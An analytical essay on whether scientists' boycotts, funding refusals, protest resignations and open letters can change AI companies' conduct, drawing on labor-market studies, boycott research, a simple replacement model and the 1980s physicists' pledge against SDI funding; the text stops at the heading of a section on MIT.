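# Do Scientific Boycotts and Funding Refusals Change the Behavior of AI Companies?

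## What scientists can withhold from an AI company

Scientists who object to an AI company's conduct can refuse its money, stop cooperating with it, resign from its staff in protest, or sign an open letter against it. These methods are older than the AI industry. Physicists refused missile-defense money in 1985, and some universities and journals later turned away money from tobacco companies. In 2026 mathematicians pledged not to work for AI companies. Some organizations changed course after such protests and others did not, and outsiders can rarely tell at a glance whether the protests were the reason. The effect of a protest depends largely on what the company gets from scientists and how easily it could get the same thing from someone else.

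### What companies and scientists get from each other

Most importantly, scientists supply AI companies with labor. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers in the United States to government employment records. The share of these researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. The share of academics leaving for industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% over the 2010s and early 2020s. The records end in 2021. More recently, industry's share of new graduates has fallen, though the number it hires has not. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026*, 65% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2024, down from a peak of 77% in 2022.

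With these people on staff, companies need little outside help to build their products. Of the 95 notable AI models that appeared in 2025, Stanford HAI credits 87 to industry, five to collaborations between companies and universities, and one to academia. Universities publish more research than companies do, with 68% of AI publications in 2024 compared with 11.5%. But scientists cannot easily withhold their ideas from the frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), because anyone can read a published paper. To keep their work from these companies, researchers would have to stop publishing, which would keep it from everyone else too.

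Scientists can more easily withhold recruits, whom companies look for at conferences. NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, drew about 26,000 people in 2025. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) studied ICLR, another large conference, which makes both accepted and rejected papers public. They compared authors whose papers were accepted with similar authors whose papers were of similar quality but were rejected. Among students and postdocs, acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the conference's corporate sponsors within three years by 10 percentage points. The study does not measure the effect of sponsorship itself, so the sponsors might have found the same people without it. Still, the largest technology companies sponsor ICLR almost every year, and the economists interpret this spending as an investment in networking and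 recruitment.

Companies also depend on scientists' judgment. More than 45% of papers at AI conferences have at least one industry author, and other researchers check those papers before publication (peer review). Akcigit and colleagues list peer review, replication and independent evaluation among the things universities still contribute now that they cannot match the companies' computing power. Outside experts also advise companies and test their systems, and a company gains credibility when an independent expert finds nothing badly wrong. That credibility is hard to buy, because an expert's approval is less convincing once the company has paid for it.

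A good reputation among scientists may even lower a company's wage costs. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, say that talented people join companies partly for the chance to publish and win academic esteem. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, cite studies in which industry research jobs that allow publication attract people at salaries roughly 20% lower than comparable jobs that forbid it. If scientists came to find it embarrassing to work at a particular company, it would presumably have to pay more for the same people. How much more is a guess, because the 20% figure reflects the value of being allowed to publish rather than the value of a company's reputation.

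The most visible benefit that companies offer scientists is pay. Akcigit and colleagues estimate that in 2021 an AI researcher had to earn $1.94 million to be in the top 1% of earners in industry, compared with $392,000 in academia (both in 2015 dollars). Academics who left for industry ended up earning 63% more than similar academics who moved between universities. Some scientists work in both. Between 2017 and 2021, 11.5% of academic AI researchers held more than one job, and that count misses most consulting.

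Company grants matter less than the pay gap might suggest. In fiscal 2024 businesses paid $188 million, or about 5%, of the $3.96 billion that American universities spent on computer science research, while the federal government paid $2.6 billion, according to *Higher education R&D expenditures at institutions in the standard form survey population*, a table from NCSES, the US government's statistical agency for science. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) searched the acknowledgments of papers at ten leading AI conferences from 2018 to 2022. About 10% of the papers thanked a company for funding, and 51% thanked a public or non-profit body. The sample leaves out NeurIPS, and the 10% is a lower bound because authors do not always acknowledge their funders.

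Company money nevertheless reaches many researchers. Cook (2022), in *Optimists at Heart*, relays a finding that 84% of tenure-track computer science faculty at four top North American universities had received funding from large technology companies at some point in their careers. A company can pay for only a small part of a field's work and still have funded a studentship or research award at some point in most of the field's leading departments.

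Companies also give computing credits, which are free or discounted time on their servers. These matter most to laboratories that study large models, since few universities can afford the machines. Schneier and Sanders report that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent $380 billion on building AI in 2025. Working with a company also brings attention. Färber and Tampakis (2023), in *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications*, found that papers with a company author collect significantly more citations. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) estimates that joint academic and industry preprints on AI rose by about 48% from 2024 to 2025. Many conferences rely on company sponsorship, so an organizer who turns sponsors away has to raise fees or find the money elsewhere.

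### The four levers

*Funding refusal* means declining a grant, gift or sponsorship because of who offers it. The company keeps its money but loses a connection to a laboratory and its students, some influence over what the laboratory studies, and the use of a university's name. One refused grant makes no financial difference to a company that spends tens of billions of dollars a year on AI. Scientists also lose something by refusing, but how much varies. A professor with a large federal grant may lose little, while one whose experiments need a company's servers may have to change research topics. The person harmed is often a doctoral student whose salary the grant would have covered.

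A *scientific boycott* is an agreement among researchers to stop some or all cooperation with an organization, usually until it meets a demand. They might stay away from the company's events, decline to review for its workshops, end joint projects or turn down its jobs. How much this harms the company depends on how easily it can replace what they withhold, so it matters who joins. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2025), in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, found that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions are the most likely to leave for industry. According to Schneier and Sanders' account of that study, top-cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move in the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. A pledge by senior professors not to take company jobs therefore withholds little labor that the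 company was about to get. To have an effect, it would have to influence the professors' students or damage the company's reputation.

Those students have the most to lose by joining. A tenured professor who skips a sponsor's reception misses a reception, whereas a student may miss a job. Boycotts have also to hold together, because each member who quietly defects can pick up the opportunities that the others have given up. (Research on consumer and academic boycotts has tried to establish when they succeed.)

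*Protest resignation* means leaving a job and publicly giving the employer's conduct as the reason. The company loses a trained person who knows its systems and gains a critic whom journalists and legislators will take seriously because he or she has seen its conduct firsthand. Other employees may follow. The scientist gives up a salary, sometimes shares in the company, and any influence inside it, and can make this protest only once per job. Resignations also remove the employees most inclined to object, and a company with money can replace them with people who do not object.

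An *open letter* is a public demand or warning with named signatories, and by itself it withholds nothing. Signing takes a tenured academic a few minutes, but an employee who signs a letter about their own employer can lose a promotion or a job. The company faces bad press and perhaps questions from customers and lawmakers. Because signing is easy, a letter can gather thousands of names quickly, but for the same reason the company learns little about what the signatories would do next. A letter puts more pressure on a company when signatories show they would make a sacrifice, such as when staff credibly threaten to leave, or when it persuades a government to use powers the signatories lack.

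### Four questions to ask of each protest

When scientists demand that a company cancel a named contract, the company either does so or does not. A demand to "act responsibly" is so loose that the company can immediately claim to have met it.

A concession is anything the target does that meets a demand in whole or in part. Some concessions are only procedural, meaning the company sets up a committee, review or consultation but continues the disputed activity. These are worth recording because a review sometimes leads to a real change later, but they should not count as the change itself. Dates matter because a protest cannot have caused a decision the company made before it, even if the company announced the decision afterward.

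*Was the scientists' action needed, or would other causes have been enough?* This is by far the hardest question to answer, because it depends on what would have happened without their action.

An invented example shows the difficulty. A company named Norwell sells software that scores job applicants from video of their faces. In March, 400 researchers pledge not to attend Norwell's events or review for its workshop until it withdraws the product. In June, Norwell withdraws it. A newspaper reader would call the boycott a success, because the company fully met a clear demand within three months.

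Now suppose that Norwell's board minutes leak. They show that the largest customer canceled in January, after an audit found that the scores were close to random. The product was losing money, and a law due in September would have banned it in the company's biggest market. In February, a month before the pledge, the board voted to close the product in June. The researchers got everything they asked for, but their pledge didn't cause it. Suppose instead that the board had planned to close the product in September, and moved the date to June because two of the company's engineers joined the pledge and quit. Then the boycott would have closed the product three months early, which is a real effect but much smaller than the headline suggests.

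Board minutes seldom leak, so the evidence is usually indirect. Comparing the company with its competitors is a useful check. If companies that no scientist had boycotted dropped similar products in the same season, a common cause such as the new law is the likelier explanation. If only the boycotted company dropped its product, while its rivals faced the same law and the same unhappy customers, there is stronger evidence that the boycott worked. Participants' later statements are weaker evidence, because organizers have reason to claim a victory and a company has reason to deny that pressure worked, since an admission would invite more of it. Sometimes a protest is one of several causes, none of which would have been enough alone, and it is then fair to call the scientists' action necessary but not sufficient.

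A company may later reverse the change it made, or the disputed work may stop there and continue at another organization, which is called displacement. Norwell might bring its face-scoring product back under another name two years later, once attention has faded. Or a rival might hire Norwell's engineers and sell the same scores to the same employers. Displacement makes the protest a failure if researchers wanted job applicants to be free of face scoring, but not if they only wanted Norwell out of the business.

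### Refusing in order to stay independent

All four questions assume that the scientists want to change the company's behavior. Many who refuse company money instead want to keep their own research free of the company's influence.

Gnewuch and Ruas warn that the industry's incentives can affect which questions researchers think worth pursuing and which answers lead to grants and tenure. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites AI safety as a field where the focus of research has already shifted. Working full-time for a company has a larger effect. Akcigit and colleagues found that researchers who moved to industry published about 65% fewer papers a year and took out over six times as many patents as before, relative to those who moved between universities. A grant is a much weaker tie than a job, so these figures are weak evidence of how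 a grant affects a professor, but they give an idea of what can happen to open research when a company controls all of a scientist's time.

A laboratory that tests a company's models removes a conflict of interest as soon as it refuses the company's money. Its findings are just as independent if the company doesn't notice or gives the grant to the department next door, so replaceability, which is so important to a boycott, hardly matters here. A refusal can therefore protect a laboratory's independence even if it puts no pressure on the company. Scientists often give both reasons for refusing in the same statement, which makes it easy to call a refusal futile because the company ignored it, or effective because the scientists took none of its money.

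A laboratory that takes no money from an AI company may still need the company's permission to examine what it most wants to study. By Stanford HAI's count, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without the training code.

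## What research on boycotts and replacement predicts

Scientific boycotts of companies are too rare for good statistics. Consumer boycotts are much more common, and researchers have gathered samples of a hundred or more that include both failures and successes. The results apply only partly to scientific boycotts, because shoppers withhold purchases rather than labor or advice. They are still the best guide to how often companies give in to outside pressure, and why.

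### How often boycotted companies concede

Much of this work comes from Brayden King, a professor of management at Northwestern University. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), King studied boycotts that major US newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. About 25% of the boycotted firms conceded, according to a summary of his work by the Scholars Strategy Network, an association of academics. King later described the successes in this and earlier studies as boycotts that won "some sort of concession", a low standard that includes partial concessions.

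Many of the demands were also cheap to meet. In 2001 Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted Toyota over a television advertisement it considered racist. Toyota withdrew the advertisement and announced that it would spend 35% more with minority-owned businesses. Giving up a large contract would cost an AI company much more, so 25% is probably too optimistic for demands of that kind.

Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott got heavy press coverage, and coverage had a larger effect on companies whose reputation had recently fallen. King also expected companies with falling sales to concede more readily. He reports that the results support his model as a whole, but he singles out the combination of press coverage and a damaged reputation.

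Lost sales seem to matter less in boycotts than the name suggests. In the Institute for Policy Research's *Do Boycotts Work?* (2017), King explains that shoppers are slow to change their habits and that many boycotters were never the company's customers, as when animal-rights activists boycott KFC. Soule (2021) cites an exception in *Do Social Movements Improve Corporate Behaviors?*, a 2009 boycott that cost Fruit of the Loom $50 million in sales after it closed a factory in Honduras. Senior professors' pledges not to take company jobs have much the same flaw as the KFC boycott, since many of them would probably not have taken those jobs anyway.

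King (2011), in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, measured how boycott announcements affect share prices. He found 133 boycotts in five national newspapers, with 189 publicly traded targets, and could analyze 177 of those targets. For each, he estimated how the share price would normally have moved with the market and compared this with its actual movement on the day of the announcement and the day after. He excluded cases that coincided with other important company news, such as an earnings report. On average, the price fell 0.46% below its expected level. Large companies lost more, while companies with spare cash or a high place in *Fortune*'s list of admired companies lost less. The type of group behind the boycott made no measurable difference to this initial fall.

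For each article that had already appeared about a boycott, the company's share price fell about 0.63% more on the next day that newspapers mentioned it. But most boycotts got very little coverage after the announcement, averaging 0.59 further articles in six months. Boycotts by large organizations got over ten times as much follow-up coverage as those by informal groups, and celebrity support increased coverage almost fourfold. The most admired companies got 4.4 times as much as unranked ones, so the good reputation that protects a company at first later draws more coverage of the boycott.

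Press coverage of a protest seems to matter more than its size. King and Soule (2007), in *Social Movements as Extra-institutional Entrepreneurs*, studied protests against companies over 28 years. The protests cut share prices by 0.4% to 1.0% on average, and larger protests did no more harm than small ones, according to BYU News' *BYU study stock prices drop when protests make headlines*. If the same holds for open letters, more signatures would add little unless journalists write about them.

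Companies can also respond without conceding anything. McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, counted the press releases in which 221 boycotted firms advertised their good works. The average rose from 2.4 in the six months before a boycott to 3.4 in the six months after, and none of the later releases mentioned the boycott. The increase was larger when the boycott got more media coverage. An AI company might announce a research fund or a fellowship in the weeks after a protest that asked for something else.

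Committees and reports are harder to judge. King and his coauthors followed 300 large US corporations from 1993 to 2009 and found that activism often led to a board committee or published report on social responsibility. The companies that activists targeted most often were the most likely to take these first steps, which led to larger reforms over time, according to Kellogg Insight's *How do activists create change*. But in slides for a seminar, King (2021) wrote that movements too often win symbolic gestures, while Soule, his former coauthor, argued the other side.

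### Why the success rate is too high

King could count only boycotts that reached a national newspaper, and a boycott nobody has heard of is unlikely to change a company's behavior. Baron (2003) points out that people mostly remember the boycotts that worked, and suspects that a complete record would show that most boycotts failed. McDonnell and King think the targets of unreported boycotts probably did not respond at all.

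According to Innes (2004), more than 200 firms in the United States faced organized boycotts between 1988 and 1995, or about 25 a year. King's newspaper sample includes 189 targets over 16 years, or about 12 a year. If the newspapers missed half of all targets and none of the missed targets conceded, the success rate would fall from 25% to about 12%. The two counts cover different kinds of company, so 12% is an illustration rather than an estimate.

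Studies that rely on newspaper reports can also understate the effect of boycotts. Some companies change course when they hear that a boycott is coming, and newspapers seldom report a boycott that never starts. Innes cites evidence that the threat of a boycott helps explain why some companies adopt greener policies.

Some of the effect on concessions that King attributes to media coverage could also come from how bad the company's conduct was. Journalists probably write most about the worst conduct, which a company may have had to stop anyway.

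### Leaving and speaking up

Scientists who work for a company, or closely with one, can also argue with its managers. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described the choice between "exit", which means leaving, whether by quitting a job or buying from someone else, and "voice", which means staying and trying to get the organization to change.

When dissatisfied people leave an organization, the pressure on it from complaints can weaken. Hirschman gave the example of the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad even though its customers could send their goods by truck. The customers who cared most about good service switched to trucks, so the railway lost the people most likely to complain, and public money made up for the lost revenue. Something similar could happen at an AI company if its most worried researchers resigned and its investors covered the resulting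 losses.

The threat of exit, however, can strengthen voice. Managers have more reason to listen to someone who might leave, if they believe the threat and would miss the person. They are less likely to believe it from a researcher whose visa depends on the job. They also have no reason to bargain with someone who will leave whatever they do. Hirschman's third term, loyalty, is the attachment that makes people stay and argue for a while before they go.

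### A model of replacement

The force of a threat to leave depends on how many people make it and how well the company could manage without them. A simple model puts this together:

Loss to the company = (number who refuse × value of each × share that cannot be replaced) + damage to its name

The company concedes when this loss is greater than what it would lose by conceding. The value of each person is what the company gains from them beyond what it pays them. Damage to the company's reputation includes lost customers, trouble with recruitment, and closer scrutiny from public authorities. Kellogg Insight's *In an Era of Easy Outrage, When Should Brands Take a Stand?* describes the last two as effects of bad publicity.

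Suppose scientists want a company to give up a contract that earns it $20 million in profit (all numbers here are invented). In one case, ten professors refuse its grants. In the other, 400 of its 500 researchers threaten to quit, much as OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

| | Ten professors refuse grants | 400 researchers threaten to quit |
|---|---|---|
| Value of each | $50,000 | $3 million |
| Share that cannot be replaced | 10% | 60% |
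| Direct loss | $50,000 | $720 million |
| Damage to the company's name | $200,000 | $100 million |
| Total loss | $250,000 | $820 million |
| Cost of conceding | $20 million | $20 million |
| Does the company concede? | No | Yes |

The professors have almost no leverage of their own. Even if the company could replace none of them, it would directly lose only $500,000. They could win only if the damage to the company's reputation were about a hundred times that, so they would need a lot of press coverage or allies with more to withhold.

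The 400 researchers could win easily, but a much smaller group might not, because a company can replace 12 people much more easily than 400. If twelve people worth $3 million each to the company refused, and it could not replace 60% of that value, it would lose $21.6 million, enough to make it give up the contract. If it could replace 90%, it would lose $3.6 million and keep the contract. The share of value that a company cannot replace rises with the number who refuse, so doubling the size of a walkout can more than double its effect.

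In the model, a threat is certain to be carried out, but managers will ask how many people would really leave. If they expect only eight of the 400 to go, the threat will have little effect. The researchers face the same uncertainty, because each would rather not resign alone. A public list of names helps by showing everyone how many others have committed.

Managers may refuse even an inexpensive demand because they worry about setting a precedent. If they give up one $20 million contract, they may expect demands about the next five and count those costs as well. Timing also matters, because a person who is irreplaceable in the week before a product launch may be easy to replace over the following year. Instead of conceding or taking the loss, managers can also raise pay, set up a committee or persuade half of the group to stay.

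The model also leaves out the possibility that protesters sometimes convince managers to change their minds, in which case the size of the loss hardly matters. And because it predicts only what one company will do, it doesn't account for the activity moving to a competitor.

### Did AI researchers have this kind of power?

Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, made a similar argument about AI. He reviewed activism from 2013 to 2019, including the campaign against autonomous weapons and protests by Google staff against Project Maven, a military contract. He thought researchers had won some of these disputes largely because they were scarce. Companies struggled to replace them and could not run their projects with only a few people left. AI specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said in 2019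 that "there aren't enough researchers to go around".

Researchers were also fairly united, since they went to the same few conferences and shared professional norms. They began campaigning before governments and companies had settled their positions. Belfield thought that a company with millions of ordinary users, such as Google, was easier to pressure than one like Palantir, which depends on a few large clients. However, few technology workers belonged to unions, and non-disclosure agreements kept many from speaking publicly even after they left.

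Belfield expected some of these advantages to shrink. Universities were training more AI specialists, and he thought a larger community might be less cohesive. Companies would also need fewer highly skilled people if they moved from research to building products with existing methods. He could not tell whether demand for researchers would grow faster than supply. The community has grown since then, and its members can no longer rely on knowing one another.

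His evidence shares a weakness with the newspaper samples. He chose prominent cases, several of them apparent victories, and looked for what had made them possible. He also mentions less successful efforts, such as letters from technology workers against contracts with US immigration agencies. But a handful of well-known cases cannot show how often researchers failed, or whether the companies had other reasons to give way.

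A survey from the same period better shows how many researchers were willing to act. In autumn 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues wrote to 3,030 researchers who had published at two leading conferences, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Each respondent gave an opinion on two of three kinds of military work. Those who opposed other researchers doing the work then said what they would do if their own organization took it on.

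Among respondents, 58% strongly opposed work on autonomous weapons, compared with 20% for surveillance tools and 6% for military logistics. If their organization decided to work on autonomous weapons, 31% of all respondents said they would resign or threaten to resign, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. Among those who opposed such work, 75% said they would avoid doing it themselves, and fewer than 1% said they would do nothing.

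In the invented company above, 31% of the research staff would be 155 people, enough to do serious damage. The real number would probably be much lower. It is easy to say in a survey that one would resign, and the question combined resigning with threatening to resign. People who answered were also more likely to work at universities than people who did not, so many of them were imagining a protest against a university rather than a company that paid them in shares. The opinions also date from 2019, before many of today's researchers had entered the field, and those already in it may have changed their minds about military work since.

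The survey shows that a protest's chance of success depends on the work being protested. A company that wants to build autonomous weapons may struggle to find willing researchers, while one that wants to improve military supply chains can probably replace anyone who objects.

Researchers also depend on other groups. In a study summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2022), Cihon, Schuett and Baum (2021) examined how workers, managers, investors, the media and others can change the way companies govern AI. They concluded that these groups achieve most when they act together. Employees know what a company is building but may not be free to talk about it, while journalists can publish the story and investors can question the board. Outside researchers can test the product and show that the employees' worries are justified. But when several groups push at once, it is hard to tell how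 much the scientists contributed.

### When AI does more of the research

When Belfield wrote, people did nearly all AI research. AI systems now do a growing share of it, which could make researchers easier to replace. In the invented walkout, if the 100 researchers who stay could use AI to do most of what the other 400 did, the share of value that the company cannot replace might fall from 60% to 10%. That would cut the direct loss from $720 million to $120 million. Research would also depend more on computing power, which the company owns, so people who left would find it harder to start a competitor. Managers might then take their threats less seriously.

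On the other hand, a researcher who directs many AI systems gets more done, so the company loses more when that person leaves. If the value of each researcher rose from $3 million to $18 million while the irreplaceable share fell to 10%, the direct loss would again be $720 million. Researchers lose bargaining power only if they become replaceable faster than they become productive. I can't estimate the net effect precisely, but it is unlikely to be the same for everyone. The few people who decide what to investigate may gain bargaining power, while those who mainly write code or run experiments may lose it.

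Stanford HAI reported a recent fall in industry's share of new AI PhDs. The number that companies hired did not fall, so the share probably fell because more people graduated, as Belfield had predicted, rather than because companies needed fewer researchers. The figures end in 2024, which is too early to show how the AI systems of 2026 have affected demand.

Automation is less of a threat to the influence of outside experts. A company may no longer need a professor's help to solve a problem, but it cannot get an independent endorsement from its own AI system. As technical labor becomes easier to replace, approval may become the most valuable thing that outside scientists can withhold.

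### Does refusing only help less scrupulous people?

Many scientists who share the protesters' worries still think refusing is a mistake. If a careful researcher turns down a job, the company hires the next candidate, who may care less about the risks. The work goes ahead with one fewer person inside to object to it. If a laboratory refuses a grant to study a product's harms, the money may go to a laboratory that asks easier questions. And if a company gives up a contract, a less careful competitor may win it.

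This argument is strongest when many qualified people don't object to the work, as with military logistics. It also makes sense for someone with real authority, such as a person who can delay the release of an unsafe model, because it would be a serious loss if they resigned and someone more compliant took over.

The case is weaker for most employees. A junior engineer contributes labor every day but may never get a chance to influence an important decision. If the engineer refuses the job, the replacement is usually not as good, since the company presumably made its first offer to the person it wanted most. The difference may be small for one engineer, but it still hurts the company, and the harm grows as more people refuse.

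The argument also fails when everyone applies it separately. Each of the 400 researchers in the example could truthfully say that the company would manage without them, but if all of them stayed for that reason, the company would keep a workforce it could not have replaced. Whether one person's refusal makes a difference depends on what the others do, so organizers try to get commitments before anyone has to act.

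People who stay to exert influence also need some prospect of leaving. If managers know that an employee will put up with anything, they can listen politely and carry on as before. Colleagues who have resigned make the threat of leaving more believable, provided that enough critics remain to use it. The argument for staying also deserves some suspicion when it comes from someone whose salary depends on it, because that person would find it convenient whether or not it is correct.

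A researcher can combine the two approaches by staying and naming in advance a decision that would make them leave. For example, they might agree to work on a company's models but promise to resign if it sold them for use in autonomous weapons. This keeps a critic inside the company and gives managers a specific reason to avoid that decision. It works only if the limit is clear enough that both sides would recognize when the company had crossed it, and if the researcher then leaves.

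## Scientists who refused military research, from Star Wars to KAIST

In 1985 and 1986, thousands of American physicists and engineers pledged not to take money from President Ronald Reagan's missile-defense program. The pledge did not stop the program. In April 2018, more than 50 AI researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a leading South Korean university, over a research center it had opened with an arms company. They got the promise they wanted within a day, though KAIST may have given up nothing by making it.

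### The pledge against Star Wars

In March 1983 Reagan called for a shield that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The research program that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon became known as Star Wars. The Pentagon proposed to spend $26 billion over five years on technologies such as lasers, particle beams and interceptors.

The program's managers wanted universities to take part. In March 1985 James Ionson, an astrophysicist who ran SDI's Innovative Science and Technology office, briefed 240 academics from 124 institutions and handed out a list of research he would pay for. About 3,000 inquiries followed. Ionson told the meeting that academic participation would add "prestige" to SDI and encourage Congress to fund it more generously. According to Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists* (1985), MIT's president, Paul Gray, complained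 that Ionson wanted more than research, and said nobody should take SDI-funded work at MIT as the university's endorsement. Three years later Ionson called the suggestion that he had founded the office partly to win support on campus "absolute garbage", as Charles reported in *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus*.

David Wright, a postdoc at Cornell University, and Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student there, began campaigning against SDI grants in May 1985. In June they circulated a petition among the faculty. In an early version quoted in Physics Today, they argued that SDI's political acceptance depended on individual scientists agreeing to work on it. John Kogut and Michael Weissman started another petition at the University of Illinois, and the organizers later merged the two.

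*The Strategic Defense Initiative* (Thomsen, 2018) reprints the final text of the pledge. The signers argued that no feasible system could protect the population from a Soviet attack, and that a more limited one would speed up the arms race. They warned that SDI money would bring secrecy to campuses. They also thought that anyone who took the money would lend their institution's name to the program just as its managers were looking for prestigious names to show Congress. They pledged "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds".

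The signers refused SDI funding without offering to accept it if the program changed, so SDI's managers had little reason to bargain with them. The signers hoped instead to persuade the public and Congress, which could cut the budget.

Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* reported that 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed by May 13, 1986, when the organizers held a press conference in Washington. The signers included Steven Weinberg, Philip Anderson and other Nobel laureates. The organizers counted 59 physics research departments in which a majority had signed. At Illinois, 53 of the 73 physics faculty had signed by the end of September 1985, Physics Today reported. A year later the signers included 57% of professors in the country's top 20 physics departments, according to a 1986 news item reprinted in Optics & Photonics News'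 *30, 20 and 10 Years Ago in OPN*.

These numbers made it harder for officials to dismiss the opposition as a few familiar critics. In September 1985, SDI's chief scientist, Gerold Yonas, was still calling opponents "the same two dozen people" who had opposed an earlier missile-defense system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bitter Debate*. By the following spring, Simon Worden, an assistant to the head of SDI, acknowledged that many physicists had signed petitions and felt strongly. But he said the signers were only a small percentage of people in technical and engineering fields, and that SDI paid for very little basic research anyway.

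### Who took the money

National laboratories and companies could have carried on with most of the SDI program even if every professor in the country had signed and kept the pledge. Ionson's office received about 3% of the program's budget, and universities held about half of the office's contracts, according to Physics Today's *Ionson and Mense Leave SDIO* (1988). If university contracts were about as large as the others, campuses got roughly 1.5% of the SDI budget this way. This estimate excludes large laboratories that universities ran for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, where SDI paid for about a quarter of the research in 1985.

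Many professors did not sign the pledge. The budget of Ionson's office rose from $28 million in fiscal 1985 to $111 million in fiscal 1986, according to GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1986), a report by Congress's auditors. In fiscal 1988 the office had $108 million, enough for about 550 contracts employing some 2,200 scientists, engineers and graduate students. Three times as many people had signed the pledge, but Ionson could recruit the 2,200 he needed from everyone who had not.

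Engineers were more willing than physicists to take SDI money. At Cornell, between a fifth and a quarter of the electrical engineering faculty expressed some interest in SDI contracts, and at Illinois the petition made even less headway among engineers. Charles describes a Cornell electrical engineer, J.R. Shealy, who saw SDI as a way to pay for research on growing semiconductor crystals rather than as a plan to shoot down missiles. Weinberg, a theorist of elementary particles, probably had much less technical work to offer the program, so his refusal mainly denied it the use of a famous name.

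The pledge also went further than many physicists' opinions. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that opposed SDI, paid a polling firm to interview 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society. Respondents opposed deploying SDI systems by 62% to 23%, but favored basic laboratory research on SDI by 77% to 21%. A physicist who thought the shield would never work could therefore take money to study lasers without feeling inconsistent. The organizers answered that Congress would still count that physicist as a supporter.

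Signers risked losing other Pentagon funding as well as SDI grants, a reasonable worry for a young physicist. *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'* quoted Peter Meyers, an assistant professor of physics, as saying that the military was "where the money is these days". In July 1985 Donald Hicks, who was about to become an undersecretary of defense, told senators that he had little interest in funding researchers who spoke out against the department's aims, even for basic research.

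People at government and industrial laboratories had still less freedom. They seldom controlled who paid for their work, so for some, signing the pledge would have meant promising to resign. About a dozen scientists, including Anderson, wrote a milder open letter for these employees. It asked Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research, and by October 1986 more than 2,000 current and former laboratory staff had signed it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's 'star wars'*.

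Some critics of SDI also disliked the pledge. Ruina, in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, expressed deep concern about the program's goals but urged "extreme caution" about restraining university research and putting pressure on colleagues. Joseph Ballantyne, Cornell's vice-president for research, said that some opponents had first wanted to ban SDI work from the campus but then backed off. He saw no real threat to scientists who wanted to do it. The pledge bound only those who signed it, so one laboratory could take money that another had refused.

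The protests did win a concession on secrecy. To calm the dispute on campuses, Ionson announced that SDI work there would not be classified. Cornell required researchers applying for SDI money to state in writing that the university did not permit classified research and that sponsors could not use its name in publicity. The pledge was only partly responsible, because Ionson had also angered the presidents of MIT, Caltech and Stanford by exaggerating their universities' involvement. The concession may have helped Ionson recruit, since it removed one reason for refusing.

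### What Congress did to the budget

In October 1986, Kogut explained that the signers planned to slow SDI's growth and expected that Congress would then have time to reassess the program and would scrap it. Physics Today's *SDI* (1987) shows that Congress did slow the growth of SDI funding, counting the Defense and Energy departments together.

| Fiscal year | Requested | Approved by Congress | Cut |
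|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $2.00 billion | $1.62 billion | 19% |
| 1986 | $4.01 billion | $3.11 billion | 22% |
| 1987 | $5.41 billion | $3.53 billion | 35% |

Fiscal 1985 began in October 1984, months before Wright and Gronlund started their campaign, so the pledge cannot explain the first cut. The later cuts were larger, but the budget requests were growing very fast. Even after the cuts, SDI had more than twice as much money in 1987 as in 1985.

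Congress also had many other reasons to cut SDI's budget. Its Office of Technology Assessment had warned in September 1985 that the Pentagon's schedule would mean settling for immature technologies. A panel of computer programmers thought it virtually impossible to write software that would work reliably in its first battle. In May 1986, 49 senators, nine of them Republicans, wrote to complain that SDI's budget had grown faster than its technology had progressed. The petition's organizers held their press conference the same month, but this is weak evidence that they influenced the senators, since critics in Congress had been making similar points for some time. Physics Today, which had covered the petition closely, did not list it among the causes of the cuts.

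The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) outlasted Reagan's presidency, although activists had credited scientists with stopping it. Early in 1988, Science for the People, a magazine for politically radical scientists, ran an article titled "After the Boycott: How scientists are stopping SDI". The government demoted and renamed the SDI organization in 1993. SpaceNews attributes the change to a reduced strategic threat and to the failure of some technologies, mainly those meant for use in space. It also credits SDI-era investment for the ground-based missile defenses that the United States has today.

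If the pledge did help, it probably did so by denying SDI the prestige that Ionson had hoped universities would bring. A member of Congress who already doubted the program could cite opposition from physicists at the best universities. Scientists kept up this pressure after the petition drive. In a later American Mathematical Society ballot, 57% of those voting resolved that the society would lend SDI no support, as Shulman reported in *Math Society Votes Down Funding by SDI, Military*.

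Public opinion hardly changed. In January 1985, 62% of Americans polled by CBS News and *The New York Times* thought a Star Wars system could work, and 58% still thought so that November. The Union of Concerned Scientists was also campaigning against SDI in the same months, with television and newspaper advertisements. Congress would probably have cut the requests even without the pledge, though perhaps by somewhat less. But signers who mainly wanted to keep their own laboratories free of SDI's influence succeeded as soon as they refused its funding.

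### MIT and the laboratory that left

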